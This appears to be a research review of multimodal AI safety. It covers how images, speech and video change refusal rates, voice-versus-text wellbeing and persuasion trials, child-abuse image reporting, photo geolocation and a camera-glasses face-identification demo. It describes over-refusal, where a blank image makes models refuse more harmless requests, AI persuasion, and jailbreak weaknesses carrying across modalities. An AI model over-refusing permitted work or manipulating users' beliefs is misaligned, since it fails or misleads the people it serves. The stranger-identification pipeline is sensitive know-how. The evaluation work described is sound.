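A higher d′ means the model is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and a lower c means it refuses more of both. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the white image lowered c from −0.52 to −1.25 and d′ from 1.53 to 1.19, so the model refused more often but was slightly worse at judging which requests to refuse. In a test with only harmful requests, this would have looked like an improvement in safety.

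An ordinary photograph had much the same effect as the white image in most configurations. Extra text of the same length usually did not have that effect, so the longer input is not the main cause.

### A dispute about whether images matter

A month earlier, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* that refusal "depends primarily on the text query, not the image". They tested ten open models on 472 harmful requests combined with eight image conditions, including no image and a blank image. GPT-4o judged the answers. Five of the models refused more than 90% of the typed harmful requests in every condition. Zhang and colleagues call the conclusion incorrect.

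The two studies' results are closer than this suggests. For Qwen3-VL-8B, Li and colleagues found that adding a blank image raised refusals of harmful requests from 97.0% to 98.5%, and the other study found a rise from 96.9% to 98.5%. The large change for this model was in harmless requests that sound risky, which the August study did not include. That study also selected harmful requests that models consistently refuse as text, so its conclusion is reasonable for flagrantly harmful requests but doesn't hold for borderline ones.

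An image can also make a model more cautious for a good reason. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a test of conversations that become risky over several turns, compares versions with and without images. It reports that stronger models showed more awareness of the danger when they could see the image. The images in these conversations contain details relevant to safety, as a photograph of a sink would if it showed cleaning products.

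### Typed and spoken requests

The evidence on speech depends on whether the danger is in the words or in the sound. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of danger in English and Chinese. To test danger in the words, it presented the same items as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied voices and background sounds. On the largest set, 8,708 openly harmful requests, switching from text to speech barely changed the refusal rates of leading models. But when the input was spoken, the models were often less fair and less careful with private details like account numbers.

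The models did much worse when the words were harmless and only the sound signalled a risk, as when a child asks how to replace a ceiling light bulb. The strongest models could usually tell that the speaker was a child when the researchers asked them directly, and they responded appropriately when the text stated it. But when they only heard the child's voice, they often gave the same answer as they would to an adult, evidently failing to use knowledge they had.

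Audio input can still reduce unsafe responses. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) gave 23 systems either a recording or the transcript they had made of it, in situations where the speaker's voice should affect the decision. The systems carried out unsafe requests 12 percentage points less often when given the recording (interval 9 to 15), with no increase in needless caution. But the four leading systems still carried out unsafe requests about 15 percentage points more often than human volunteers (interval 2 to 27).

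Most speech studies use synthetic voices, but Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) recorded people for *RedVox*, which tested eight models on 3,414 prompts in five European languages. GPT-5.5 judged the answers. On a sample of 250, its judgements of safe and unsafe agreed well with human labels, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

In *RedVox*, adding any audio to a typed request, even silence or background noise, increased the rate of problematic answers. The rate seemed to increase further when people spoke the harmful words aloud. This seems to conflict with *VoxSafeBench*, but the two studies used different languages and voices, and the spoken prompts in *RedVox* also came with a short typed question.

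The differences between models were much larger. GPT-realtime-2 gave unsafe answers to 1.1% of the prompts and Mistral's Voxtral to 21.9%. GPT-realtime-2 gave harmless answers to another 9.9% of prompts only because it had misunderstood them. Across the eight models, the unsafe rate was 5.1% in English and 10.0% in the other languages.

The direction of the gap can also depend on the model. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), Phi-4 gave more toxic answers to audio and Qwen2 gave more toxic answers to text, though both differences were small.

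### Video and mixed inputs

There is less evidence on video, and most of it is from 2025. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) paired the same toxic prompts with a blank video, an unrelated one and a related one. LLaVA-Video-72B's safety score was 62.1% with the blank video, 59.3% with the unrelated one and 45.3% with the related one. Video-ChatGPT-7B's score instead rose from 44.7% with the blank video to about 52.5% with either of the others.

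*Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) is especially useful for comparing modalities because it converts each of 972 requests into 24 forms, including audio and video together, and scores how consistently a model handles them. *OutSafe-Bench* (2025) gives nine models a separate risk score for each modality and concludes that they are generally safer with text than with audio or video.

The AILuminate Jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, covers both text alone and text with images. All 39 models tested did worse under attack than on their ordinary safety ratings, but that result doesn't show whether images made the drop larger. A version of the ordinary AILuminate safety test that includes images is still at the research stage, according to MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate*.

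### Two explanations for the gaps

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for why safety differs between modalities. One is that developers did most of their safety training in text, and it doesn't fully carry over to pictures and sound. The other is that the training carries over along with its weaknesses.

The best evidence for the first explanation comes from Li and colleagues, who looked for individual neurons (single numbers in the model's internal calculations) that cause refusals. They found 48 to 130 such neurons per model for harmful text, but only 0 to 9 for harmful pictures. Disabling the text neurons reduced refusals of typed harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average. It also reduced refusals by about 20 points when the typed request was neutral and only the picture was harmful. Disabling the picture neurons had no consistent effect. The models therefore seem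 to rely on safeguards learned from text even when the danger is in a picture.

The models' behaviour fits this, since they were better at refusing when they could read the danger as words. With a neutral typed request, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% for harmful pictures and from 62% to 100% for pictures of harmful text. But the researchers looked only at the language part of each model, and most of the harmful pictures they used to find neurons came from one dataset. Safeguards for pictures may also be spread across many neurons, which a search for individual ones would miss.

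Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, make the case for the second explanation. Developers train a model to represent a spoken sentence in much the same way as the written one, so that it can use what it learned from text. Suppose δ measures how much the two representations differ (technically, their Kullback–Leibler divergence). The paper proves that the probability of any given kind of answer can then differ between speech and text by at most:

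√(δ/2)

If δ is 0.02, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. If δ is 2 or more, the limit is at least 100 points, so it rules nothing out. The same limit applies to refusals and to harmful answers, so a model with closely matched representations should inherit both the strengths and the weaknesses of its text training. Chen and colleagues found in their experiments that weaknesses known from text often carried over to speech.

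Each explanation probably covers part of the problem. Spoken words are close to written ones, and models refuse openly harmful requests about equally often in both. A child's voice or a dangerous scene has no typed equivalent in the user's message, and text safeguards often fail in those cases. Neither explanation accounts for the white image, which contains nothing to recognise. In most configurations, the image came after the request, so the model had already processed the words exactly as it would without the image. The image must have affected the later decision to answer or refuse.

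### How to tell the explanations apart

Average failure rates can't show whether a model's weaknesses with speech carried over from text. Suppose a model fails on 10% of 1,000 typed requests and on 10% of the same 1,000 when someone speaks them. The two groups of 100 failures should be mostly the same requests if the weaknesses carried over, but should share only about ten if the failures are unrelated.

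Researchers would also need to send the typed requests twice, because models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. The overlap between the two typed runs would show how much overlap to expect when the form doesn't change. Ford and colleagues have published their ratings, so someone could already make a rough version of this comparison for images, but without the repeat runs.

A large overlap would still be ambiguous, because some requests may be hard to judge in any form. A better experiment would be to take an open model with a known weakness, train it on text examples alone to fix that weakness, and then test the same requests as text, speech and images. If all three forms improved about equally, that would be strong evidence that safety training carries over from text to speech and images. If only the typed form improved, that would support the first explanation.

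### How far the findings reach

Like developers' own scores on difficult prompts, these rates do not estimate harm in ordinary use. Ford and colleagues found that the choice of scenario affected the results more than the choice of model, so a different set of scenarios could have produced a very different average. The white-image result may be more relevant to ordinary users, since people often attach pictures to harmless questions, but its prompts were also unusually borderline.

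The tests may also leave out safeguards that protect the public. Zhang and colleagues ran open models on their own hardware with no filters around them. Ford and colleagues reached the four commercial models through developer interfaces and could not see what moderation was in place. A chat app may add filters that block some of the harmful answers, but it may also refuse more harmless requests, so these tests can overstate harm and understate over-refusal.

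Automated judges' mistakes matter most when the difference between modalities is small. In the October study of image properties, the judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time, and its results differed from another judge's by up to 18 percentage points. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of its answers to text and 7% of its answers to images. A study would then report a two-point gap that doesn't exist. The white-image results are much less vulnerable to this problem. A second judge agreed with the first on 95.3% of the answers, and every shift that was clear under both judges went in the same direction.

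## Trials with people comparing voice and text

Refusal tests and GPT-Live's scores for emotional reliance assess only what the model says. To learn whether weeks of friendly conversation leave users lonelier or easier to persuade, researchers have to assign some people to voice and others to text and compare the outcomes.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a four-week randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Its companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), gives more detail on the set-up. Participants received a ChatGPT account, agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day, and earned $100 for completing the study.

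The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of ChatGPT. One was text only, and the other two used Advanced Voice Mode, instructed to be either more engaging than usual or more distant and professional. They also randomly assigned each person one of three tasks: daily personal topics (such as a treasured memory), daily practical topics (such as budgeting), or no set topic. The 981 people who finished were spread across the nine combinations of version and task, with an average of 109 in each.

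The trial had four main outcomes, all from questionnaires:

| Outcome | Scale | First measured |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | Start of the trial |
| Socialising with real people | 0 to 5 | Start of the trial |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |
| Problematic use of the chatbot | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |

Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of the chatbot version or the task on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

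A big average effect of voice is unlikely, because the trial was large enough that it would probably have detected one. Each version had about 327 people. By a standard calculation, comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread). Adjusting for people's starting scores would make somewhat smaller differences detectable, but the trial could still easily have missed an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

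On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the trial but also socialised less. It's hard to tell whether the chatbot caused these changes, because everyone used one. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial that included groups without a chatbot. Students who texted another student became less lonely, while a chatbot designed as an ideal supportive friend worked no better than keeping a journal. That trial used only text, but it suggests that some of the drop in loneliness in the OpenAI and MIT trial might have happened without ChatGPT.

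### Why the early results favoured voice

In their first account, in March 2025, Phang and colleagues reported that people in both voice groups were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than people in the text group, once the analysis controlled for how long they had used ChatGPT. With longer use, the distant voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text. But the current abstract, revised in October 2025, reports no significant effects of the assigned version.

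Controlling for time spent can bias a trial that compares voice and text. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but participants then decide how long to use the chatbot, partly in response to the version they received. Typing takes more effort than talking, so someone who types to a chatbot for an hour a day may be lonelier than someone who talks to one for an hour. Text would then look worse than voice among people with equal use, even if it had no effect on them.

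Adjusting for daily use can also hide a real harm. Suppose voice raises people's daily use from five minutes to ten, and the extra five minutes raise their dependence score by 0.1. An analysis that compares only people with equal use will show no difference, even though voice increased dependence. Comparing whole groups better shows what happens when a company gives people voice.

### What heavy use adds

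Most participants used ChatGPT for little more than the required 140 minutes over the four weeks, but a few used it far more. When Phang and colleagues divided the participants into tenths by time spent, the heaviest users showed significant drops in socialising and significant rises in dependence and problematic use.

This doesn't establish that heavy use caused the harm, since someone going through a breakup might both see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT more. OpenAI describes the links with extended use as "not causal". It also reports that people who were more prone to attachment in relationships, and those who saw the AI as a friend, were more likely to have negative effects.

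The group with the engaging voice and no set topic was the most common among the heaviest tenth of users, which hints that voice contributes to heavy use. But that tenth contains only about 98 people, or 11 per group if the nine groups were equally represented, so a group could come first by chance. Researchers could get stronger evidence by giving a random half of heavy users a daily time limit and checking whether their dependence falls.

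The subject of the conversations may matter more than the medium. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 981 participants' data to see whether participants preferred to discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Preferences shifted from people towards AI only when the conversations turned personal. This is a change in stated preference, which may or may not lead people to talk to their friends less.

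### People who choose voice

Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers on 398,707 conversations from ordinary ChatGPT use in October and November 2024, looking for signs of emotion such as pet names and requests for support. Most of these signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in typed ones.

In the trial, by contrast, the researchers assigned the medium at random, and ChatGPT's own messages contained emotional cues more often in text than in either voice version. The most likely explanation for the difference is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. The older cascaded voice feature also had slightly more emotional conversations than Advanced Voice Mode, although its language model did not receive the user's tone of voice. This is some evidence that more lifelike voice technology was not responsible, but Advanced Voice Mode was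 new and people may still have been getting used to it.

Because people choose whether to use voice, ordinary use is a poor guide to how voice affects them. Random assignment has a drawback too, because the effects might differ between people who want voice and people who are just assigned to it. Nearly 70% of the trial's participants had never used ChatGPT by voice before.

Shi and colleagues found that people's initial preference for a human or an AI affected how they rated support in typed conversations. They asked people which they would rather share an emotional experience with, then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute chat. Only people who had preferred the AI rated its support above a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whatever their initial preference.

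*AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), a study of interviews conducted by AI, found a similar pattern for voice. People who chose voice were especially positive about the interviews afterwards. Answers were also substantially longer by voice than by text, so people may reveal more about themselves when they speak. A better wellbeing trial would ask participants which medium they prefer, then assign one at random, and report results separately for people who got their choice and people who didn't.

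### Other weaknesses of the trial

The comparison between voice and text had two limitations. Both voice versions had altered personalities, so no group used Advanced Voice Mode as customers did. People in the voice groups could also type to ChatGPT, which would tend to reduce any difference between them and the text group.

Another problem is that the trial took its first measurement of dependence late. If a voice made people more dependent in the first few days, their starting scores already included that effect, and the trial could detect only later changes.

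Only 39% of the 2,539 people recruited finished the study. If people who found the engaging voice upsetting were more likely to drop out, the results would make it look safer than it was. Four weeks is also short for studying attachment, because a user might take months to start turning down invitations in order to talk to a chatbot.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result, and four of the eleven authors worked there. Its involvement did give the researchers access to the real product and usage records. The team registered its research questions in advance and had approval from an ethics board, and the finding about heavy users is unflattering to OpenAI. But registering questions doesn't determine how the data will be analysed, as the change in the results between March and October shows. An independent team should repeat the trial.

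### The GPT-4o persuasion study

OpenAI tested how persuasive GPT-4o's voice was on more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close. Some heard a political audio clip from either GPT-4o or a human, and others had a spoken conversation with one or the other. The AI clips shifted opinions 78% as much as the human clips, and the AI conversations shifted them 65% as much as the human conversations.

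A week later, the effect had almost disappeared. OpenAI reports an effect of 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips. Participants heard clips arguing the other side only after this second survey, so those opposing clips can't explain the fading. But OpenAI gives no figures for the human persuaders after a week, so their effect may have faded just as much.

OpenAI's testers feared that speech would make false claims more convincing, but OpenAI rated voice Low for persuasion risk and text Medium, partly because it compared them with different human baselines. It compared AI-written articles and text chatbots with articles by professional writers. The AI was no more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve cases, which was enough for a Medium rating. OpenAI compared GPT-4o's spoken conversations with live conversations with a person, which are probably much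 harder to beat than articles.

OpenAI's ratings don't show that speech is less persuasive than text, because they compare the text chatbot with professional articles and the voice model with human conversations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an article moves opinion by 4 points and a text chatbot by 5, while a human conversation moves it by 10 and an AI voice conversation by 6.5. The voice model is then more persuasive than the chatbot, even though only the chatbot outperforms its human baseline. The voice study also didn't directly test the fear about false claims.

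An AI that is less persuasive than a person can still shift opinion more in total because it can talk to many more people. If 50 volunteers each hold 20 conversations a day, they reach 1,000 people. An AI that reaches 100,000 people with 65% of the volunteers' effect per person would shift opinion 65 times as much in total, though by OpenAI's figures most of that shift would disappear within a week.

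### Trials with newer models

GPT-4o's results are a poor guide to current models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four experiments that randomly assigned people to talk with a human persuader or an AI. The AI was more persuasive than the humans, including experts. These conversations were typed, but a voice system can use the same arguments, so the 65% figure from 2024 is probably too low for a voice model built today.

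*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5 argued, in text or audio, against each participant's view on a topic such as whether social media makes people stupid. In both formats, it changed people's views more than a control conversation on an unrelated topic did. Only 24 people used audio and 32 used the comparable text version, so the study was unlikely to detect a difference between the two unless it was at least around three quarters of a standard deviation.

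The audio in that study also came from a cascaded system, so GPT-5 could not hear hesitation in someone's voice and adjust its argument. Participants could read a transcript as they listened. The experiment shows that GPT-5's arguments still persuade people when they hear them, but it does not show what a full-duplex voice system could add.

*Future You* (2025), a small study of possible benefits, let people talk to an AI version of their future self through text, voice or an animated avatar. Hope rose by 0.33 points with text and by 0.37 with either voice or the avatar, and the groups did not differ significantly. The published averages are consistent with only 23 people in each of the text and voice groups, so the study could have missed a moderate advantage for either.

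Adding a face to a voice may change its effect again. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (November 2026) describes a tool for studying this by connecting a commercial voice AI to an avatar. The paper treats the avatar's effect as an open question. The OpenAI and MIT trial compared only text and voice, so it can't answer that question or provide evidence about live video. The trial is also weak evidence for parents deciding whether to turn off voice for a teenager, since its largest age group was 31 to 40.

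### Whether voice is riskier than text

These trials do not support treating voice as generally riskier than text. The best evidence, from the OpenAI and MIT trial, indicates that voice is unlikely to cause a large average harm to wellbeing over four weeks. The persuasion studies did not compare voice and text fairly.

A small average effect could still matter in a product with this many users. If dependence scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of people are more than two standard deviations above the average. If everyone's score rose by 0.2 standard deviations, slightly less than the trial could reliably detect, about 3.6% would be above that level. Among a million users, roughly 13,000 more people would have very high dependence.

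For now, heavy use and very personal conversations are better warning signs than voice use itself. A rule that covered only voice would miss someone who types to a chatbot for five hours a day and burden people who use voice to practise Spanish. But the wellbeing trial tested the turn-based Advanced Voice Mode, so OpenAI should not assume that the 2025 result applies to GPT-Live.

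## What use after launch has shown

Evidence about some kinds of misuse has to come from products already in use, because volunteers in a trial don't upload photographs of child abuse or use a chatbot to find a former partner's home. The quality of that evidence varies a lot. US law requires companies to report child abuse images found on their services, and the yearly counts of these reports are large. Evidence about people using a photograph to find someone, or camera glasses to identify a stranger, is mostly anecdotal.

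### Abuse images uploaded to ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes two ways people misused image input. Some users uploaded abuse images and asked for detailed descriptions, and others uploaded the images as part of a sexual role-play. Both uses require a model that accepts images, but not an especially capable one.

OpenAI reports such cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. NCMEC reviews the reports and makes them available to the police. The first row below comes from one of OpenAI's half-yearly reports and the second from its *Trust & transparency* page.

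| Period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content reported |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

Reports rose by 69% in a year. The number of offenders and different images can't be read from the 126,597 reports, because OpenAI may report the same person or file several times, and it sends supplementary reports when it learns more about a serious case, such as continuing abuse of a child. The totals also include people who typed a request for abuse images without uploading anything. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of reports that began with an upload, so the totals can't show how much of the problem came from image input.

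### What a rising count can mean

Four things determine the number of reports:

reports = users × abusive uploads or requests per user × share detected × reports per detected case

Any of these factors could produce a 69% rise. If the first three each grew by 19% and the last stayed the same, the total would also rise by about 69%, even though no single factor had changed much. More users would mean more abuse on ChatGPT, but not that the typical user had become more dangerous. Better detection would be good news, because OpenAI would be catching people it had previously missed.

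In *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software, warns against reading such figures as a measure of abuse. It notes that reports may increase as more organisations get better tools, even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

A change in the law can also increase the number of reports. Online platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC attributes the twelvefold rise to Congress making such reports compulsory in between, and considers the higher figure a more realistic picture of a problem that already existed.

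A change in OpenAI's policy could instead lower the count. In 2025 the company said it reported every upload of an abuse image and every request for one, and immediately banned the account. In November 2026 it introduced a warning for people who try to find abuse images through ChatGPT. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI deletes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, and may close the account or report it to the authorities after repeated violations. If a warning replaces a report in some of these cases, the count could fall without any change in what people attempt.

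OpenAI could make the figures much more informative by publishing how many uploads it scans. It could also check a random sample of uploads with the same detector every six months and publish the number of abuse images per million. Because the detector would stay the same, a change in that rate would probably reflect a change in what people upload.

### How much reported misuse begins with an image

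NCMEC's national figures cover many companies and include more detail about how people used AI. Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025, of which 1.5 million had some connection to generative AI. OpenAI's reports for the first half of the year equal about 0.35% of the full-year total, so ChatGPT accounts for a small part of the abuse images that companies find online.

Even the 1.5 million is misleading as a measure of misuse. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of those reports after scanning data for training its models, and they contained nothing that could help the police find an offender or a victim. NCMEC divides the others as follows:

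| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Using AI tools to alter abuse files, without a prompt | More than 145,000 |
| Connected to AI, but with too little information to tell how | More than 133,000 |
| Uploading images with a text prompt to try to generate abuse images | More than 30,000 |
| Abuse images in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Generating or possessing AI-generated abuse images | More than 7,000 |
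| Other exploitation, such as grooming through chat | 3,000 |

About 182,000 of these reports concern people who altered, generated or possessed such images, or tried to generate them. In about 175,000 of them, or 96%, the person started from an existing image or file. This is the strongest evidence from real use that image input matters for a serious harm. The tools probably include many image editors very different from ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't apply to chatbots in particular.

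The true share may also be lower than 96%, because uploads are easier to catch than typed requests. Companies compare each uploaded file with a list of hashes, digital fingerprints of images that reviewers have already confirmed as abuse. NCMEC shares more than 12 million of these hashes with companies. A match is strong evidence, but a company has to interpret a typed request, which may use slang or be framed as fiction.

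Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies also differ in how they use the "Generative AI" box on NCMEC's reporting form. One company might tick it whenever someone uploads an abuse photograph to a chatbot, while another might tick it only if the image itself looks AI-generated. Adding their reports together would mix two different problems.

Reports also differ in how useful they are. NCMEC lists the companies that made at least 100 reports in 2025 and whose reports lacked, more than half the time, the information needed to work out where the offence happened. The list includes xAI and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, though NCMEC says xAI's reports improved in early 2026. OpenAI made well over 100 reports but is not on the list.

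Since 2023, NCMEC has recorded more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated abuse images. This figure is much smaller than the number of reports, but it is the closest to actual harm because each case, unlike a report, represents a known child. The true number of victims is certainly higher, because investigators identify only some of the children.

### OpenAI's detector for abuse images

Hashes can't detect a new photograph, because no reviewer has seen it before. For new images, companies use a classifier, a program that estimates how likely an image is to show abuse. In 2025 OpenAI used one made by Thorn, a child protection organisation. In November 2026 OpenAI released its own, which approved organisations can use free of charge, and published a model card for it (OpenAI, 2026). ROOST calls this the first model card for any classifier of child abuse images.

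OpenAI estimated from user uploads that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 of them showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 200, raising the share of correct flags from 20% to 38%. Reviewers would see far fewer innocent family photographs, and fewer users would have a stranger look at their pictures. The classifier did not cause the rise in reports between early 2025 and early 2026, because OpenAI released it afterwards.

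Companies that tried the classifier early had varied results. According to Newsroom America, reviewers at fal, which runs image and video models for developers, confirmed previously unknown abuse material in 72% of high-confidence flags. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a company may have reasons not to ban someone whose image was correctly flagged. Even the share of correct flags would vary between services, because it depends on how common abuse images are among the uploads.

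OpenAI also measured how well the classifier worked for different groups of children. It detected 61.3% of the abuse images labelled as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups, according to *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026). The classifier also does worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video.

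If the test images resemble those that people upload, counts based on this classifier will understate the abuse of Black children in particular. Fixing the fault would then increase the number of reports. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that other companies' classifiers have similar biases, but those companies publish no model cards, so outsiders cannot check. Rodriguez and colleagues also praise OpenAI for disclosing the gap, but one of them, Camille François, works at ROOST, which built OpenAI's classifier into its own software, so the praise is not entirely independent. The numbers are easier to trust because they come from OpenAI and reflect badly on it.

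### Why tests before launch could not cover this

OpenAI expected people to upload sexual images, and in 2023 it already had a check for explicit uploads to GPT-4V. But in 2025 it described requests for descriptions and role-play based on abuse images as "novel patterns of abuse", which suggests that it learned about these requests from its users.

More red teaming would not have solved the problem, because US law makes it a crime to possess or create child abuse images. OpenAI says that this rules out testing a model with them, "even simulated" ones. Testers can try typed requests and lawful pictures, but they can't upload an abuse image to see whether the model describes it. OpenAI supported a New York bill that would legally protect companies doing some of this detection work.

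Developers can test part of the system. NCMEC gave OpenAI controlled access to images from past cases, which OpenAI used to train and evaluate its classifier. The evaluation measures how often the classifier recognises an abuse image, but not what ChatGPT does with an image the classifier misses. This gap matters most for the groups in which the classifier misses more than a third of abuse images.

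The person who uploads an abuse image usually had it already, so image input did not cause the original abuse. It adds harm through what the model produces and through another viewing of the child's abuse. If a company has good detection, image input can also help the police find offenders who would otherwise have kept their files to themselves. When OpenAI sees evidence of ongoing abuse, it investigates further and sends NCMEC a supplementary report for priority handling.

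### Finding where a photograph was taken

Image input had been available in ChatGPT for well over a year before its use to work out where photographs were taken became a prominent concern. In 2023, GPT-4V could seldom narrow a photograph's location further than the city. In spring 2025, users found that OpenAI's new reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, did much better. One of these models, o3, could zoom in on part of a photograph and search the web, so it could, for example, read a half-hidden shop sign and then look up the shop's branches.

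The added risk came from a stronger model with better tools, since the input had not changed. OpenAI had foreseen the danger and tested for it in 2023, but the reassuring result was out of date within two years. Users could not have seen the difference from the upload button.

Greater precision in locating photographs matters most when the person searching already knows the general area. A man looking for a former partner may well know which city she moved to, but a model that identifies the street in a photograph may let him find her home. A test that reports only the average error in kilometres could miss this risk, because the average depends heavily on photographs that the model places in the wrong country. It would be more useful to report how often the model gets within 100 metres.

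The examples that users shared in 2025 are weak evidence of how often the models correctly identify where a photograph was taken. People are more likely to post a startling success than a wrong guess, and a model may recognise a view that appears in thousands of holiday pictures. A fair test would use photographs that have never been online, with the hidden location data removed, and would include dull subjects such as a kitchen window or a suburban pavement, which are closer to what someone might post from home.

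Refusing to say where a photograph was taken blocks legitimate uses along with harmful ones, because a stalker, a journalist checking a war photograph and someone sorting through a dead relative's albums can all ask the same question. A developer could treat landmarks differently from houses, or give only a rough area for pictures that seem to show a private home. Either rule would still sometimes fail, since a stalker can crop out the house and send only the view across the street.

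### Cameras worn on the body

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed how a person wearing camera glasses could identify strangers. Their project, I-XRAY, streamed video from Ray-Ban Meta glasses to a computer, where a program picked out faces and looked them up on PimEyes, a face-search service. A language model read the web pages PimEyes found and worked out a likely name. People-search sites then supplied details such as a home address. The students tried the system on people they met in public and did not release the code.

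I-XRAY was a demonstration, so it shows that such a system is possible but not how often anyone uses one. It also reveals a weakness in the safeguards that OpenAI and others built in 2023 against naming people in photographs. The language model in I-XRAY did not have to process images of faces. It picked out names from the text of web pages, an ordinary task that there is little reason for a model to refuse, so a refusal rate of 98% for photographs of people would have made no difference.

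The companies foresaw that people would want to identify strangers, but they did not foresee every way of combining their models with other tools. The ability to identify strangers came mainly from PimEyes, which already existed and worked on any photograph. The Ray-Ban Meta glasses made it easier to use PimEyes without being noticed. Someone photographing a stranger with a phone usually has to point it at them, and the stranger may object or walk away, but glasses point wherever the wearer looks. The glasses have a small light that comes on during recording, but it protects only people who notice it and know what it means.

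Continuous video also records people the user may not have chosen to film, whereas someone taking a photograph chooses a moment and a subject. A person who wears a running camera on the way to work records everyone in view, including children and people leaving a clinic. At one frame per second, the camera produces 3,600 images an hour.

Mistakes multiply in the same way. In a hypothetical example, if a wearer passes 600 people in an hour and the software gives 1% of them the wrong name, it misidentifies six people, none of whom is likely to find out. At the same error rate, someone who looks up one photograph has a 1% chance of misidentifying the person in it.

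Most chatbot safeguards also depend on the model refusing a request, such as a question about who someone is. Glasses that compare every face with a database in the background need no such request, so faces have to be protected earlier, for example by blurring them on the device before any model receives the video, as OpenAI did with photographs from Be My Eyes users. The blind testers' objection would apply here too, since a blind person may have more use than anyone for glasses that say which friend has just walked in. Glasses could recognise only people who had agreed to it, but the software would still have to scan everyone else's face to check whether they were on the list.

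### Voice and shared screens

For voice, some of the best evidence from real use comes from the GPT-Live test prompts taken from users' own conversations. Advanced Voice Mode scored low on the prompts about illicit behaviour, which suggests that some users had been getting answers they should not have had. OpenAI did not report how many ordinary conversations the cases came from, so the score doesn't show how often this happened.

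The 2024 tests had not predicted this weakness, but the sound may not have caused it. If the models received only transcripts of the recordings, Advanced Voice Mode was responding to the words alone and failed because it handled difficult requests poorly. Playing the original recordings to the same model would show how much the sound adds to the problem.

Harm through voice is also harder to detect afterwards. An abuse image is illegal in itself, and a hash can identify it in any account. There is no similar way to identify a caller's frightened tone, and a company that keeps only transcripts could miss it when investigating a complaint.

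Live screen sharing, like a camera worn on the body, can capture things the user didn't mean to share. A user can check a screenshot before sending it, but someone who shares a live screen to get help with a spreadsheet may also share a message that pops up from a friend about a medical test. The friend never agreed to this and will probably never know, so the leak is unlikely to appear in any count of incidents. Refusal tests would miss it too, because the user's request is harmless. A developer could look for such leaks before launch by having testers share screens on which private messages appear at random, and checking whether the model repeats or stores them. Sharing a single window instead of the whole screen would be a simple safeguard.

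## Whether staged rollouts reduce exposure

Some faults appear only when people start using a product. A staged rollout can limit how many people encounter them first. OpenAI has launched new inputs in stages three times since 2023, and its figures for the first launch are detailed enough to estimate how much the delay reduced exposure.

### Three launches and what each one held back

| Date | Step |
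|---|---|
| February 2023 | Be My Eyes employees start testing GPT-4's image input |
| March 2023 | Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people join the pilot |
| Summer 2023 | More than 1,000 people test image input in a developer trial |
| September 2023 | The Be My Eyes test group reaches 16,000, and OpenAI begins the broad release |
| May 13, 2024 | GPT-4o launches with text and image input |
| July 30, 2024 | A small group of subscribers gets Advanced Voice Mode |
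| September 2024 | Advanced Voice Mode reaches paying users generally |
| October 1, 2024 | Outside developers get speech input in a public beta |
| December 12, 2024 | Live video and screen sharing reach ChatGPT's phone apps |
| July 8, 2026 | GPT-Live launches in ChatGPT without video or screen sharing |
| September 10, 2026 | Outside developers get GPT-Live-1 |
| September 23, 2026 | GPT-Live gains plugins |

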